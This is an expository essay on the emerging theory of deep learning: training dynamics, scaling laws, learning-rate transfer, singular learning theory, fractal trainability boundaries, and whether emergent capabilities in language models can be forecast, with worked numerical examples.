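Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is already taking shape, which they call learning mechanics. In physics, mechanics describes how forces move objects. In training, the gradient moves the parameters, and the update rule of gradient descent is the equation of motion. Developers choose this rule, as well as the architecture, data, loss and method of setting the initial parameters, so theorists know the equations from the start, whereas physicists often have to infer theirs from observation. Theorists can also record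 every parameter and gradient during a run, then change one thing and repeat the run.

Simon and colleagues conclude that a theory is hard to build because networks are complex, not because they are opaque. The equations connect millions or billions of parameters, and nobody has a good mathematical description of the images or text that go into them. Nobody can follow every molecule in a balloon either, but the pressure of the gas still obeys a short formula. They expect averages over many parameters and examples to obey similar laws. They cite five kinds of evidence: models that people can solve exactly, networks of infinite size, simple laws found by measurement, rules for choosing training settings, and patterns that very different networks share.

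### A network that learns in steps

The simplest two-layer network has one input, x, which it multiplies by a parameter a and then by a parameter b. Suppose the correct output is sx, so that training has to bring the product u = ab up to a target strength s. If x² averages 1, the squared-error loss is

L = ½(s − ab)²

With very small steps, gradient descent changes each parameter at a speed equal to the downhill slope:

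da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

By the product rule, u then changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² is 2u and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The solution is a logistic curve. While u is close to zero it grows slowly, because its growth is proportional to its size. It then speeds up, and slows down again as it approaches s. Starting from u₀, it reaches half its target at

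t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s)

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe and colleagues found exact solutions for the learning dynamics of deep linear networks with many inputs and outputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the initial weights line up with the task, the solution separates into independent learning curves, one for each pattern that links inputs to outputs. A stronger pattern has a larger s. The next table shows three patterns that start at u₀ = 0.001.

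| Strength of pattern (s) | Learned at t = 2 | t = 4 | t = 6 | t = 8 | t = 12 | t = 16 | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 75% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 10% | 45% | 86% | 100% | 100% | 6.2 |
| 0.25 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 18% | 62% | 92% | 11.0 |

The network has learned almost none of the strongest pattern at t = 2 and almost all of it at t = 6. This jump and the order in which the patterns appear come from multiplying two small parameters, without anyone programming them. The loss and the functions the network can compute do not explain them, because a single-layer network can compute the same functions and, with the same loss, follows the equation du/dt = s − u. Starting from zero, it reaches half of every target at t = 0.7, whatever the pattern's strength.

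The initial weights control how abrupt the jump looks. For any small u₀, the network takes 2.2 units of time to go from 10% to 90% of the strongest pattern, but a smaller u₀ makes the wait beforehand longer. If u₀ is a millionth, the network reaches the halfway point at 6.9 instead of 3.5, and the rise looks more abrupt because it follows a longer wait.

A linear network could not serve as a pedestrian detector because it can represent only linear functions. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that adding layers does not remove this limit but does change how the network learns. Deep linear networks are useful models because ordinary networks show similar plateaus and sudden improvements. According to *Neural networks* (2023), they also reproduce much of what psychologists had simulated with nonlinear networks when studying how infants learn concepts. Theorists have solved some special cases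 that are nonlinear in both the data and the parameters, but Simon and colleagues concede that no unified framework covers them.

### Networks of infinite width

Theorists can also simplify a network by making it infinitely wide, with infinitely many neurons in each layer. Any single neuron then stops mattering, much as single molecules do not matter to the pressure of a gas. How the network learns depends on how theorists scale down its output as the width grows. If they divide the output by the square root of the width, the features inside the network hardly change during training, and it learns by combining the random features it started with. They call this the lazy regime. If they divide by the width itself, they get the rich regime, in which the weights have to move further to have an effect and the network learns new features.

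The same contrast appears in small networks. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduced, a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and turned towards the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely moved. The multiplier, which a developer could easily regard as a technical detail, determined whether the network found those directions. The loss fell in the lazy case too, so the loss alone would not have shown the difference.

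Many theorists believe that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and admit that nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. They say that a general benefit of finite size would refute it, if developers could not get that benefit any other way.

### Scaling laws

The best-known laws of deep learning came from measurement. Researchers trained many networks of the same type and found that the loss on new data falls smoothly as they add parameters, data or computation. A widely used form of the law is

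L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the costs of having a limited model and limited data. Researchers estimate all five constants from smaller training runs.

Suppose E is 1.7, a model's limited size adds 0.4, and its limited data adds 0.3, so that its loss is 2.4. If both exponents are 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the 0.4, because 10^−0.3 is about 0.5, and the loss would fall to 2.2. Ten times as much data as well would lower it to 2.05. Without more data, no increase in size could bring the loss below 2.0. Developers can use such calculations to decide how to divide a budget between a larger model and more data before they pay for the large run.

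The law predicts average loss, which can hide a high loss on a small group. Suppose a pedestrian detector has a loss of 0.05 on 99% of pictures of people but 1.0 on the 1% that show wheelchair users. Its average loss is 0.0595, so a scaling law for average loss cannot distinguish it from a second detector with a loss of 0.0595 on everyone. By the cross-entropy formula, however, the first detector gives wheelchair users a score of about 0.37, below the threshold of 0.448 at which SMIRK reports a pedestrian, while the second gives them 0.94.

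A researcher could fit a separate curve to wheelchair users, but would first have to decide to measure them. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits separate constants for each test of language models in this way. One of the exponents ranges from 0.37 to 0.71 across five tests. Researchers also dispute whether such curves can forecast particular abilities.

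Theorists also do not know why the exponents have the values they do. Some attribute them to the structure of the data, others to the architecture or the optimiser. Simon and colleagues concede that no framework can reliably calculate the exponents in advance across realistic settings, and they call such a calculation the decisive test for any theory of scaling. Until theorists can do this, developers can use the laws to extrapolate from runs they have carried out, but the laws would be less useful to someone who changed the kind of data or the architecture and had no earlier runs to fit.

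### Transferring the learning rate

Theory has been more directly useful for choosing the learning rate η. Developers normally find a good value by trial and error, which costs too much for a very large model. With the usual set-up, a value that works for a narrow network is too high for a wide one.

Each neuron adds up one contribution from each of the w neurons in the layer below. Because the initial weights are random, these contributions partly cancel and their sum grows only like √w, so dividing the initial weights by √w keeps the sum's size steady as the width grows. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. Many optimisers move each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, which changes the neuron's sum by something like η times w. A network eight times as wide therefore changes its sums about eight times as much per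 step, and dividing η by the width corrects this.

The full set of rules is called the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) gives the example of a small image model with a width of 128 that worked best with a learning rate of 0.0028. At a width of 1,024, μP would set the rate for the hidden layers to one eighth of that, 0.00035, without further search. Developers use this method, and *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* took its learning rate from a small model in the same way.

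Practitioners were using learning rate transfer before it was proved, and the proof covers much less than they use it for. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives what it describes as the first proof, which applies to deep linear networks. It shows that the best learning rate under μP approaches a fixed value above zero as the width grows. Simon and colleagues concede that infinite-width theory does not fully explain why transfer works at the widths people use, because a full explanation would also have to show how quickly the best rate approaches its limit.

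Experiments have found other limits. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* reports that the learning rate transferred well to wider models but not to a substantially deeper one, which is consistent with a theory that deals only with width. The test was hard because it also moved the rate from one data set to another. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports research in which transfer worked mainly early in training. Developers also had to adjust weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero, to make transfer work for longer.

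Learning-rate transfer is the clearest case of theory replacing trial and error in large models. It predicts a good learning rate, but not what the model will learn. It may still help developers indirectly, because if small and large models train in comparable ways, an experiment on the small one is better evidence about the large one.

### Similar results from different networks

Simon and colleagues' remaining evidence is that networks with different designs often learn much the same thing. One example comes from diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures. When researchers trained models with quite different architectures on the same images and gave them the same noise, the models produced nearly identical pictures. If architecture makes so little difference, a theory may be able to ignore most of its details and concentrate on the data.

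How far this similarity extends is uncertain. Researchers also compare the representations inside networks, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that whether these appear to converge depends on the similarity measure used. Networks that are similar on typical inputs can also differ on rare ones. For example, two detectors could agree on nearly every street scene but disagree about a child under an umbrella.

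### Fit against complexity

Singular learning theory, based on work by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is a separate attempt to explain why networks learn in stages. Simon and colleagues see it as a different set of tools for the same goal. The theory starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. In the two-parameter network above, a = b = 1 gives the same output as a = 2 and b = ½. Classical statistics assumes that different parameters give different predictions, so much of it does not apply to these "singular" models, which Watanabe's theory covers.

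The theory's main quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters. Near a trained model, the parameter settings with loss within ε of the minimum occupy a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ when ε is small. For two parameters, u and v, with loss u² + v², these settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is (u + v)², changes in u and v can cancel, so the settings form a strip with width proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. In simple cases like these, λ is half the number of independent directions that raise the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a large value indicates a more complex solution, and that researchers have found different values in models with similar training losses.

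The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which considers every setting of the parameters and assigns each a probability based on how well it explains the data. After n examples, the learner favours the group of similar settings with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n

The first term measures how badly the settings fit the data, and the second measures how complex they are. As the amount of data, n, increases, fit matters more relative to complexity because n grows faster than ln n.

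Suppose a detector could use either a simple rule or a more complex one. The complex rule's loss is 0.01 lower, but its λ is higher by 5. The learner switches to the complex rule when 0.01n exceeds 5 ln n.

| Examples (n) | Gain in fit (0.01n) | Cost in complexity (5 ln n) | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | Simple |
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 40.0 | Simple |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | About equal |
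| 6,000 | 60.0 | 43.5 | Complex |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | Complex |

The change is fairly sudden because differences in free energy affect the odds exponentially. If we leave out the smaller terms of the formula, the odds are about 90 to 1 in favour of the simple rule at 3,650 examples and about 100 to 1 in favour of the complex rule at 4,690. As in the linear network, a smooth equation produces an abrupt change without anyone programming it.

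Unlike a Bayesian learner, stochastic gradient descent follows one setting of the parameters at a time, without comparing it to alternatives. The n in the formula also counts examples, not training steps. Even if the formula is exactly right for a Bayesian learner, only experiments can show whether it helps predict the order in which a trained network acquires its abilities.

### Tests on transformers

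Researchers in developmental interpretability use these ideas to track how structure forms inside a network during training. They estimate λ by sampling parameter settings close to the current ones and measuring how much the loss rises on average. If the loss rises little, many nearby settings work about equally well, and the estimate is low.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided the training run into five stages by marking a boundary wherever the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour.

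| Training steps | Change in estimated λ or in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Parts that look back at the previous token formed; the estimate of λ fell |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Parts that find an earlier match and help continue the pattern formed; in-context learning improved |
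| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Runs with other seeds divided into similar stages. The match between stages and abilities is good evidence that λ tracks something real, because the researchers could draw the boundaries without knowing what the model had learned. This is useful for finding emergent properties, since engineers can notice a change in λ before they know what to test for.

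A second model in the same study shows why that could matter. It had about 50,000 parameters and learned to continue numerical patterns from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large numbers. The estimate of λ fell sharply over the same period, while the average loss improved steadily.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not show that changes in λ cause changes in ability, and a later version of their paper's title replaced "Drives" with "and". They also cannot fully explain why λ fell during some periods. Neither earlier example explains these falls, because the linear network only adds patterns as it trains and the switch in the table raises λ. The free-energy formula permits a fall if the loss stays the same, but nobody has worked out why it happened in these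 models.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) later tested the estimates of λ on larger language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* compares the estimates with how far the models could be compressed, for example by storing each parameter with fewer bits, before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates could generally be compressed less, and over much of training the relationship was close to a straight line. This independent check is valuable because nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. It supports λ as a measure of complexity, but it does not test whether the free-energy formula predicts when a model will change.

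*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), reports a stricter test. They studied how Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, learned to close nested brackets, so that "( [" is followed by "]" and then ")". By removing parts of the model and checking how its predictions changed, they identified 26 components that carry out the task. They then measured how steeply the loss rises around each of the model's 144 components at 154 points during training.

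When the steepness around a component changed, its effect on the predictions tended to change too, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But most of this was a trend shared by the whole model, since pairing each component's steepness with the median effect of all components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. At the end of training, an estimate of λ ranked the components in roughly the same order as their effects on artificial strings of brackets, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the relevant components.

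Ji and colleagues also found that the usual way of estimating λ moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the method was no longer measuring the neighbourhood of the trained model. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. In one typical range of settings, the correction for more complicated shapes was about 0.03%. The estimate also kept growing as they made the measurement more sensitive, instead of settling on a single number. Hoogland and colleagues, however, had found stage boundaries in their small numerical model that standard measures of curvature did not reveal. Researchers therefore still need to show that singular learning theory adds something to simpler measures in large language models.

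The evidence that the theory can predict the timing of changes is weaker still. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested whether differences in free energy predict how long a small network takes to move from one solution to another, as energy differences help predict the speed of chemical reactions. The results were mixed. The paper did recover the theory's value of λ, r(2d − r)/2, for a simple linear network with d inputs, d outputs and a narrow middle layer of r neurons. With d = 10 and r = 2, the network has 40 parameters, but four directions of change don't affect the output, so λ is half of the remaining 36, or 18. So far the theory is better at describing solutions than at predicting when training will reach them. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory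 to systems that learn from rewards.

### The fractal boundary

Some experiments seem to count against simple laws of training. If the learning rate η is too high, the parameters overshoot and the loss grows without limit. For one parameter θ with loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature, each step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. Training converges if η is between 0 and 2/h and diverges if it is larger, so the boundary between convergence and divergence is the single point η = 2/h.

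Sohl-Dickstein mapped this boundary for small networks in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024). He varied two hyperparameters (settings that people choose, such as the learning rates of two layers) and recorded which combinations made training converge. The boundary was fractal in every configuration he tried. Magnifying it revealed more detail across more than ten orders of magnitude. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) describes his networks as having 16 hidden neurons and 272 free parameters, and also reports fractal-like boundaries for transformers.

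The fractal dimension of the boundary indicates how much this limits prediction. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. Sohl-Dickstein found values between 1.17 and 1.98. If someone knows the two settings only to within a small error δ, the share of combinations whose outcome is in doubt scales as δ^(2−D), where D is the dimension. Measuring the settings 100 times more precisely reduces that share to a hundredth of its previous value if the boundary is smooth, to about an eighth if the dimension is 1.55, and to about nine tenths if it is 1.98.

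Such boundaries do not require a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports that adding a small wave to a simple loss function made the boundary fractal once the wave was strong enough to make the loss non-convex, meaning that its graph no longer curved upwards everywhere. No general theory yet predicts when a boundary will be fractal or what its dimension will be.

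These results rule out any simple formula for which combinations of settings converge and which diverge. Near the boundary, running the training may be the only practical way to find out. Laws could still hold for combinations further inside the convergent region, where developers try to work. One of Sohl-Dickstein's fractal examples was a deep linear network, the type for which Saxe and colleagues had found exact solutions. Both results can be true of the same network because the exact solutions assume very small steps, while the fractal appears where the steps are large enough to make training unstable.

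Simple laws can hold even close to instability. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which developers computed the gradient from the whole data set at every step. The largest curvature of the loss typically rose during training to about 2/η, the limit for the one-parameter example, and then stayed near that value. Theorists can now explain much of why it stops there, though not why it rises in realistic networks.

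The fractal experiments also measured only whether the loss converged, and a diverging run is easy to notice. For emergent properties, it matters more whether two successful runs with nearly identical settings can produce models that behave differently. Sohl-Dickstein's maps do not show whether this happens, but it is a reasonable worry, since he cites earlier findings that the final loss can depend chaotically on the settings.

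### Objections and replies

A common objection to learning mechanics is that good researchers have tried and failed for decades to build a theory of neural networks. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has worked well only recently, so theorists have many new regularities to explain and can test their ideas much faster. They add that more people from physics, mathematics and neuroscience have joined the work, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the theory is succeeding. Simon and colleagues have set themselves a clearer test by listing ten open problems, including predicting the scaling exponents, that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade.

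Critics also object that the models theorists understand are too simple to reveal much about large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that building up to language models will take considerable time, but they point to partial theories that already help, including scaling laws and learning-rate transfer. That reply is convincing on cost and efficiency but less so on behaviour, because none of these theories would have shown the SMIRK team that its detector confused people with cylinders. Simon and colleagues also accept that theory plays little part in everyday practice and that work on large models is still "more alchemy than science", which was Rahimi's charge.

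Others say that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, and that equations for parameters are too detailed to capture it. Simon and colleagues answer that people will need to study networks at several levels, as they study living things through physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics would be the physics, mechanistic interpretability the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals the psychology. The comparison is helpful, but it also partly supports the critics, because knowing physics does not let anyone deduce how an animal will behave. Even with a complete physics of training, engineers might be similarly unable to deduce how a model will behave.

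Some critics think the missing theory is a theory of data, and the effect of the cylinder images on SMIRK's detector supports this view. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers need both a theory of how networks learn and a theory of the structure in data. They count the second as part of learning mechanics and list developing it as another open problem.

Describing meaning mathematically may be the hardest problem for anyone who wants to predict emergent properties. Simon and colleagues admit that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they invite readers to try writing a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. A law for how quickly a detector learns to recognise wheelchair users would likewise need a mathematical description of what images of wheelchair users have in common, or at least a collection of such images that people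 had labelled.

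## Can new capabilities be predicted before they appear?

Developers can use scaling laws to forecast a large language model's average loss before they train it. They care more about what the model will be able to do, and specialists disagree about whether anyone can predict that. Much of the disagreement is about capabilities that appear abruptly.

### Abilities that extrapolation misses

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They collected dozens of examples and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, as did versions of Google's LaMDA with fewer than 68 billion. Asking a model to write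 out its reasoning before answering helped with maths problems only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more.

A flat trend in performance can mislead experts. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given a single worked example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a different design. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance without the suggested changes.

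Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring could be hiding gradual progress. On six tests, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were still close to chance. They thought this was at best a partial explanation, because they could not use it to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

### The metric argument

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that researchers often create the jumps in capability by choosing a harsh metric. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an entire n-token answer right with probability pⁿ. The table shows the results for a ten-token answer.

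| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score (whole answer right) | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

If answers are ten tokens long and errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes an average of three wrong tokens per answer but adds only about 0.11 to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one wrong token and adds about 0.55. A short test makes the improvement look even more sudden, because a model with a true score of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of getting none of 100 questions right and so appearing to lack the ability.

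Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. If a model's probability for the correct answer to a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, the jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept the exact-match metric but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had listed from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. They made image networks seem to gain an ability suddenly by counting a reconstructed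 picture as correct only if its error was below a cutoff.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) retells a well-known example in which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit sums right. If each answer is treated as three independent digits, the cube roots of these scores give an accuracy per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. By this measure there is no leap, since accuracy rose about 20 points when the model's size roughly doubled and another 50 over nearly four further doublings.

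This makes some abilities easier to forecast, because a developer can extend the smooth trend in accuracy per token and calculate the exact-match score from it. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues admit that real errors are not. A model that learns to carry digits, for instance, may correct several errors at once. They also explicitly leave open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities.

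Some abrupt improvements still appear when performance is measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout training on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on a similar exam called C-Eval. Scores stayed at chance until the training loss fell below a certain level and then improved, whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output changed abruptly at the same time. A loss threshold could help forecasters because they can predict loss, but they can locate the threshold only after some model has crossed it.

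### Success and failure at the same size

Researchers usually train one model of each size and draw a line through the scores. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

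Such a split creates a jump. As a simplified example, suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and success becomes steadily more common as models grow.

| Size of model | Seeds that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Very large | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average score rises evenly with model size, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. Someone who trained one model of each size would see only scores of 5% and 90%. They would have about a 39% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one had succeeded, and might wrongly conclude that increasing size had hurt performance.

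The real experiment did show one abrupt change. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, but some runs succeeded once the models had enough layers. Most seeds succeeded only at a size well above this threshold. Wei and colleagues were therefore partly right that an ability can need a minimum size, but the size at which a single series of models suddenly improves may be much larger than that minimum.

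Zhao and colleagues checked whether the metric had caused the split. They replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously, and still found two groups. They also found two groups on MMLU with a Qwen2.5 model of half a billion parameters. To avoid training it from scratch 80 times, they reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the data, some runs scored near zero and others at or above the 25% that guessing would give. All runs of a model three times as large scored about 25% or higher.

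The successful runs had mainly learned to answer in the required multiple-choice format, so the experiment is less informative about the knowledge that MMLU is meant to test. The runs also started from a trained model, which differs from training a large one from scratch. Even so, training loss across the 80 runs had a smooth distribution with a single peak, while the MMLU results fell into separate groups, so the researchers could not have predicted which runs would succeed even with a perfect forecast of training loss.

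In a third experiment, the models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit two rules, one based on grammatical structure and the other on word order. On new sentences where the rules gave different answers, most of the six-layer models always followed the grammatical rule, but some always followed the word-order rule. The three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. The larger models were more consistent, but nobody could tell from their size which rule they had learned.

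### What changes inside the model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of these differences using Pythia, a family of public language models with copies saved throughout training. They compared five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds of each. One task was to complete a repeated string of digits. Every model with 160 million parameters or more learned it, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed.

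The probability that the model gave to the correct digit stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training, copies were saved every 1,000 steps. Because this probability is continuous, a harsh metric cannot explain the jump. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that weigh earlier tokens, changed at the same time. One head began to attend to the previous token, and another to the earlier occurrence of the digit that the model had to repeat.

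Baherwani and colleagues tested whether the new attention patterns caused the jump by copying them from the model just after it into the model just before it, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. With the patterns of 16 heads copied, the earlier model could do most of what the later one could. This is much better evidence than a correlation in time, but the test is narrow because the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. When they used other digit strings with the largest models, the ability appeared at different times and depended on a partly different set of heads. The sets overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads.

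The researchers then built artificial tasks in which they knew the right attention pattern. In one, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, and the model had to learn which three. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time the model found the pattern for another output bit. In another task, the model had to attend to a few neighbouring cells in the previous row of a grid. With rows of 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they nudged its attention towards the right cells, it began to learn after about 100 steps, regardless of the length of the rows.

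These results suggest that the jumps occur because a model that attends to the wrong tokens gets little benefit from slight improvements elsewhere, so it seems to make no progress until it finds the right ones. Larger models have more attention heads, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the right tokens separately, which would explain why larger models succeed sooner. Deep linear networks also improve suddenly after long waits. However, the attention experiments cover only simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

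### Forecasting the moment of change

If some internal change reliably comes before an ability, engineers could use it as a warning. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tests this for induction, the ability to find an earlier match in a text and continue it. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later another "A". To predict that "B" comes next, a model must have recorded that "B" followed the first "A", which it does with an attention head that looks at the previous token. Howe uses the appearance of this head as the warning.

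He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order of the alarms almost exactly matched the order in which the models acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss matched the order equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. It was detecting the change as it happened, although the correlation alone would have made it look like a good forecast.

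Howe also trained models that could not acquire induction, to test for false alarms. Ten were trained on the same language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer, which is too few for induction. None triggered the alarm. He then tested his rule on new runs without changing it. The rule predicted that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was correct for all ten wider models trained with less repetition, and for nine of ten models trained on a different language.

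He also designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. The alarm then went off in all ten of the models that he had prevented from learning induction. A stricter alarm, which also required the first signs of copying in the model's predictions, gave no false alarms. The fixed delay failed as well. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between the head and the ability more than twice as long. Howe found that a ratio worked better:

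time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

If the alarm came at step 10,000, the ability would be expected to appear at about step 11,900, with a range from 11,100 to 13,600. Howe set this range before a final test with a new learning rate, and the ability appeared within it in all five runs.

The experiment is unusually careful, but the samples are small. Five successes out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rule that is right only 55% of the time. The appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 models that could not learn induction, but the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. For the original 30 models, Howe's predictions were also only modestly better than a simple guess. A guess of step 6,525 for every model would have been wrong by at most 875 steps, whereas Howe's intervals were 300 steps wide. He recorded his predictions before each test, but in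 his own public repository rather than with an outside body.

Evidence from other models supports the order of events more than the forecast. Howe found that the previous-token head appeared before induction in the public Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 model families. This was his own check, not an independent replication. Public models also usually come with too few seeds of each design to test whether the alarm predicts differences between runs. Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models needed both a previous-token head and a copying head for the digit task, which fits Howe's explanation but does not test his timing rule.

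### Forecasting scores from smaller models

A developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run needs to forecast its results. The usual method is to fit a curve to the test scores of smaller models and extend it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites research in which only a minority of such curves extrapolated reliably, and other work in which models with nearly the same loss had quite different abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes, however, that under controlled conditions accuracy often follows a simple power law in the amount of computation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that scaling laws for loss hold even for thoroughly tuned models with a few million parameters, but that extrapolating these laws still requires care.

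If every small model scores zero, there is no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by making the test easier. They show the model part of a worked solution, so that even weak models get some answers right, and measure how the score changes with both the size of the hint and the amount of computation used in training. In its simplest form, their law is

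accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

C is the logarithm of the training computation, H is the share of the solution that the model sees, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The full law adds a minimum and a maximum score. The next table gives the accuracy for each amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations, using the example values β₁ = 2, β₂ = 8 and β₃ = −46.

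| Training computation | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.03% | 2% | 50% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 50% | | |

On a test with 100 questions, two small models would probably both score zero without a hint. Their scores when given part of the solution as a hint show that seeing a quarter of it helps as much as ten times more computation. A researcher can use this comparison to forecast that the largest model will reach 50% without a hint.

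van Adrichem and colleagues tried their method on Delphi, a series of language models trained with the same recipe, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they forecast the score of one trained with a thousand times more computation to within 3 percentage points of its true value, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across five families of models and three maths and general-knowledge tests, their median error was 4.3 points, against 21 for ordinary curves. In one case, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was 3 points off.

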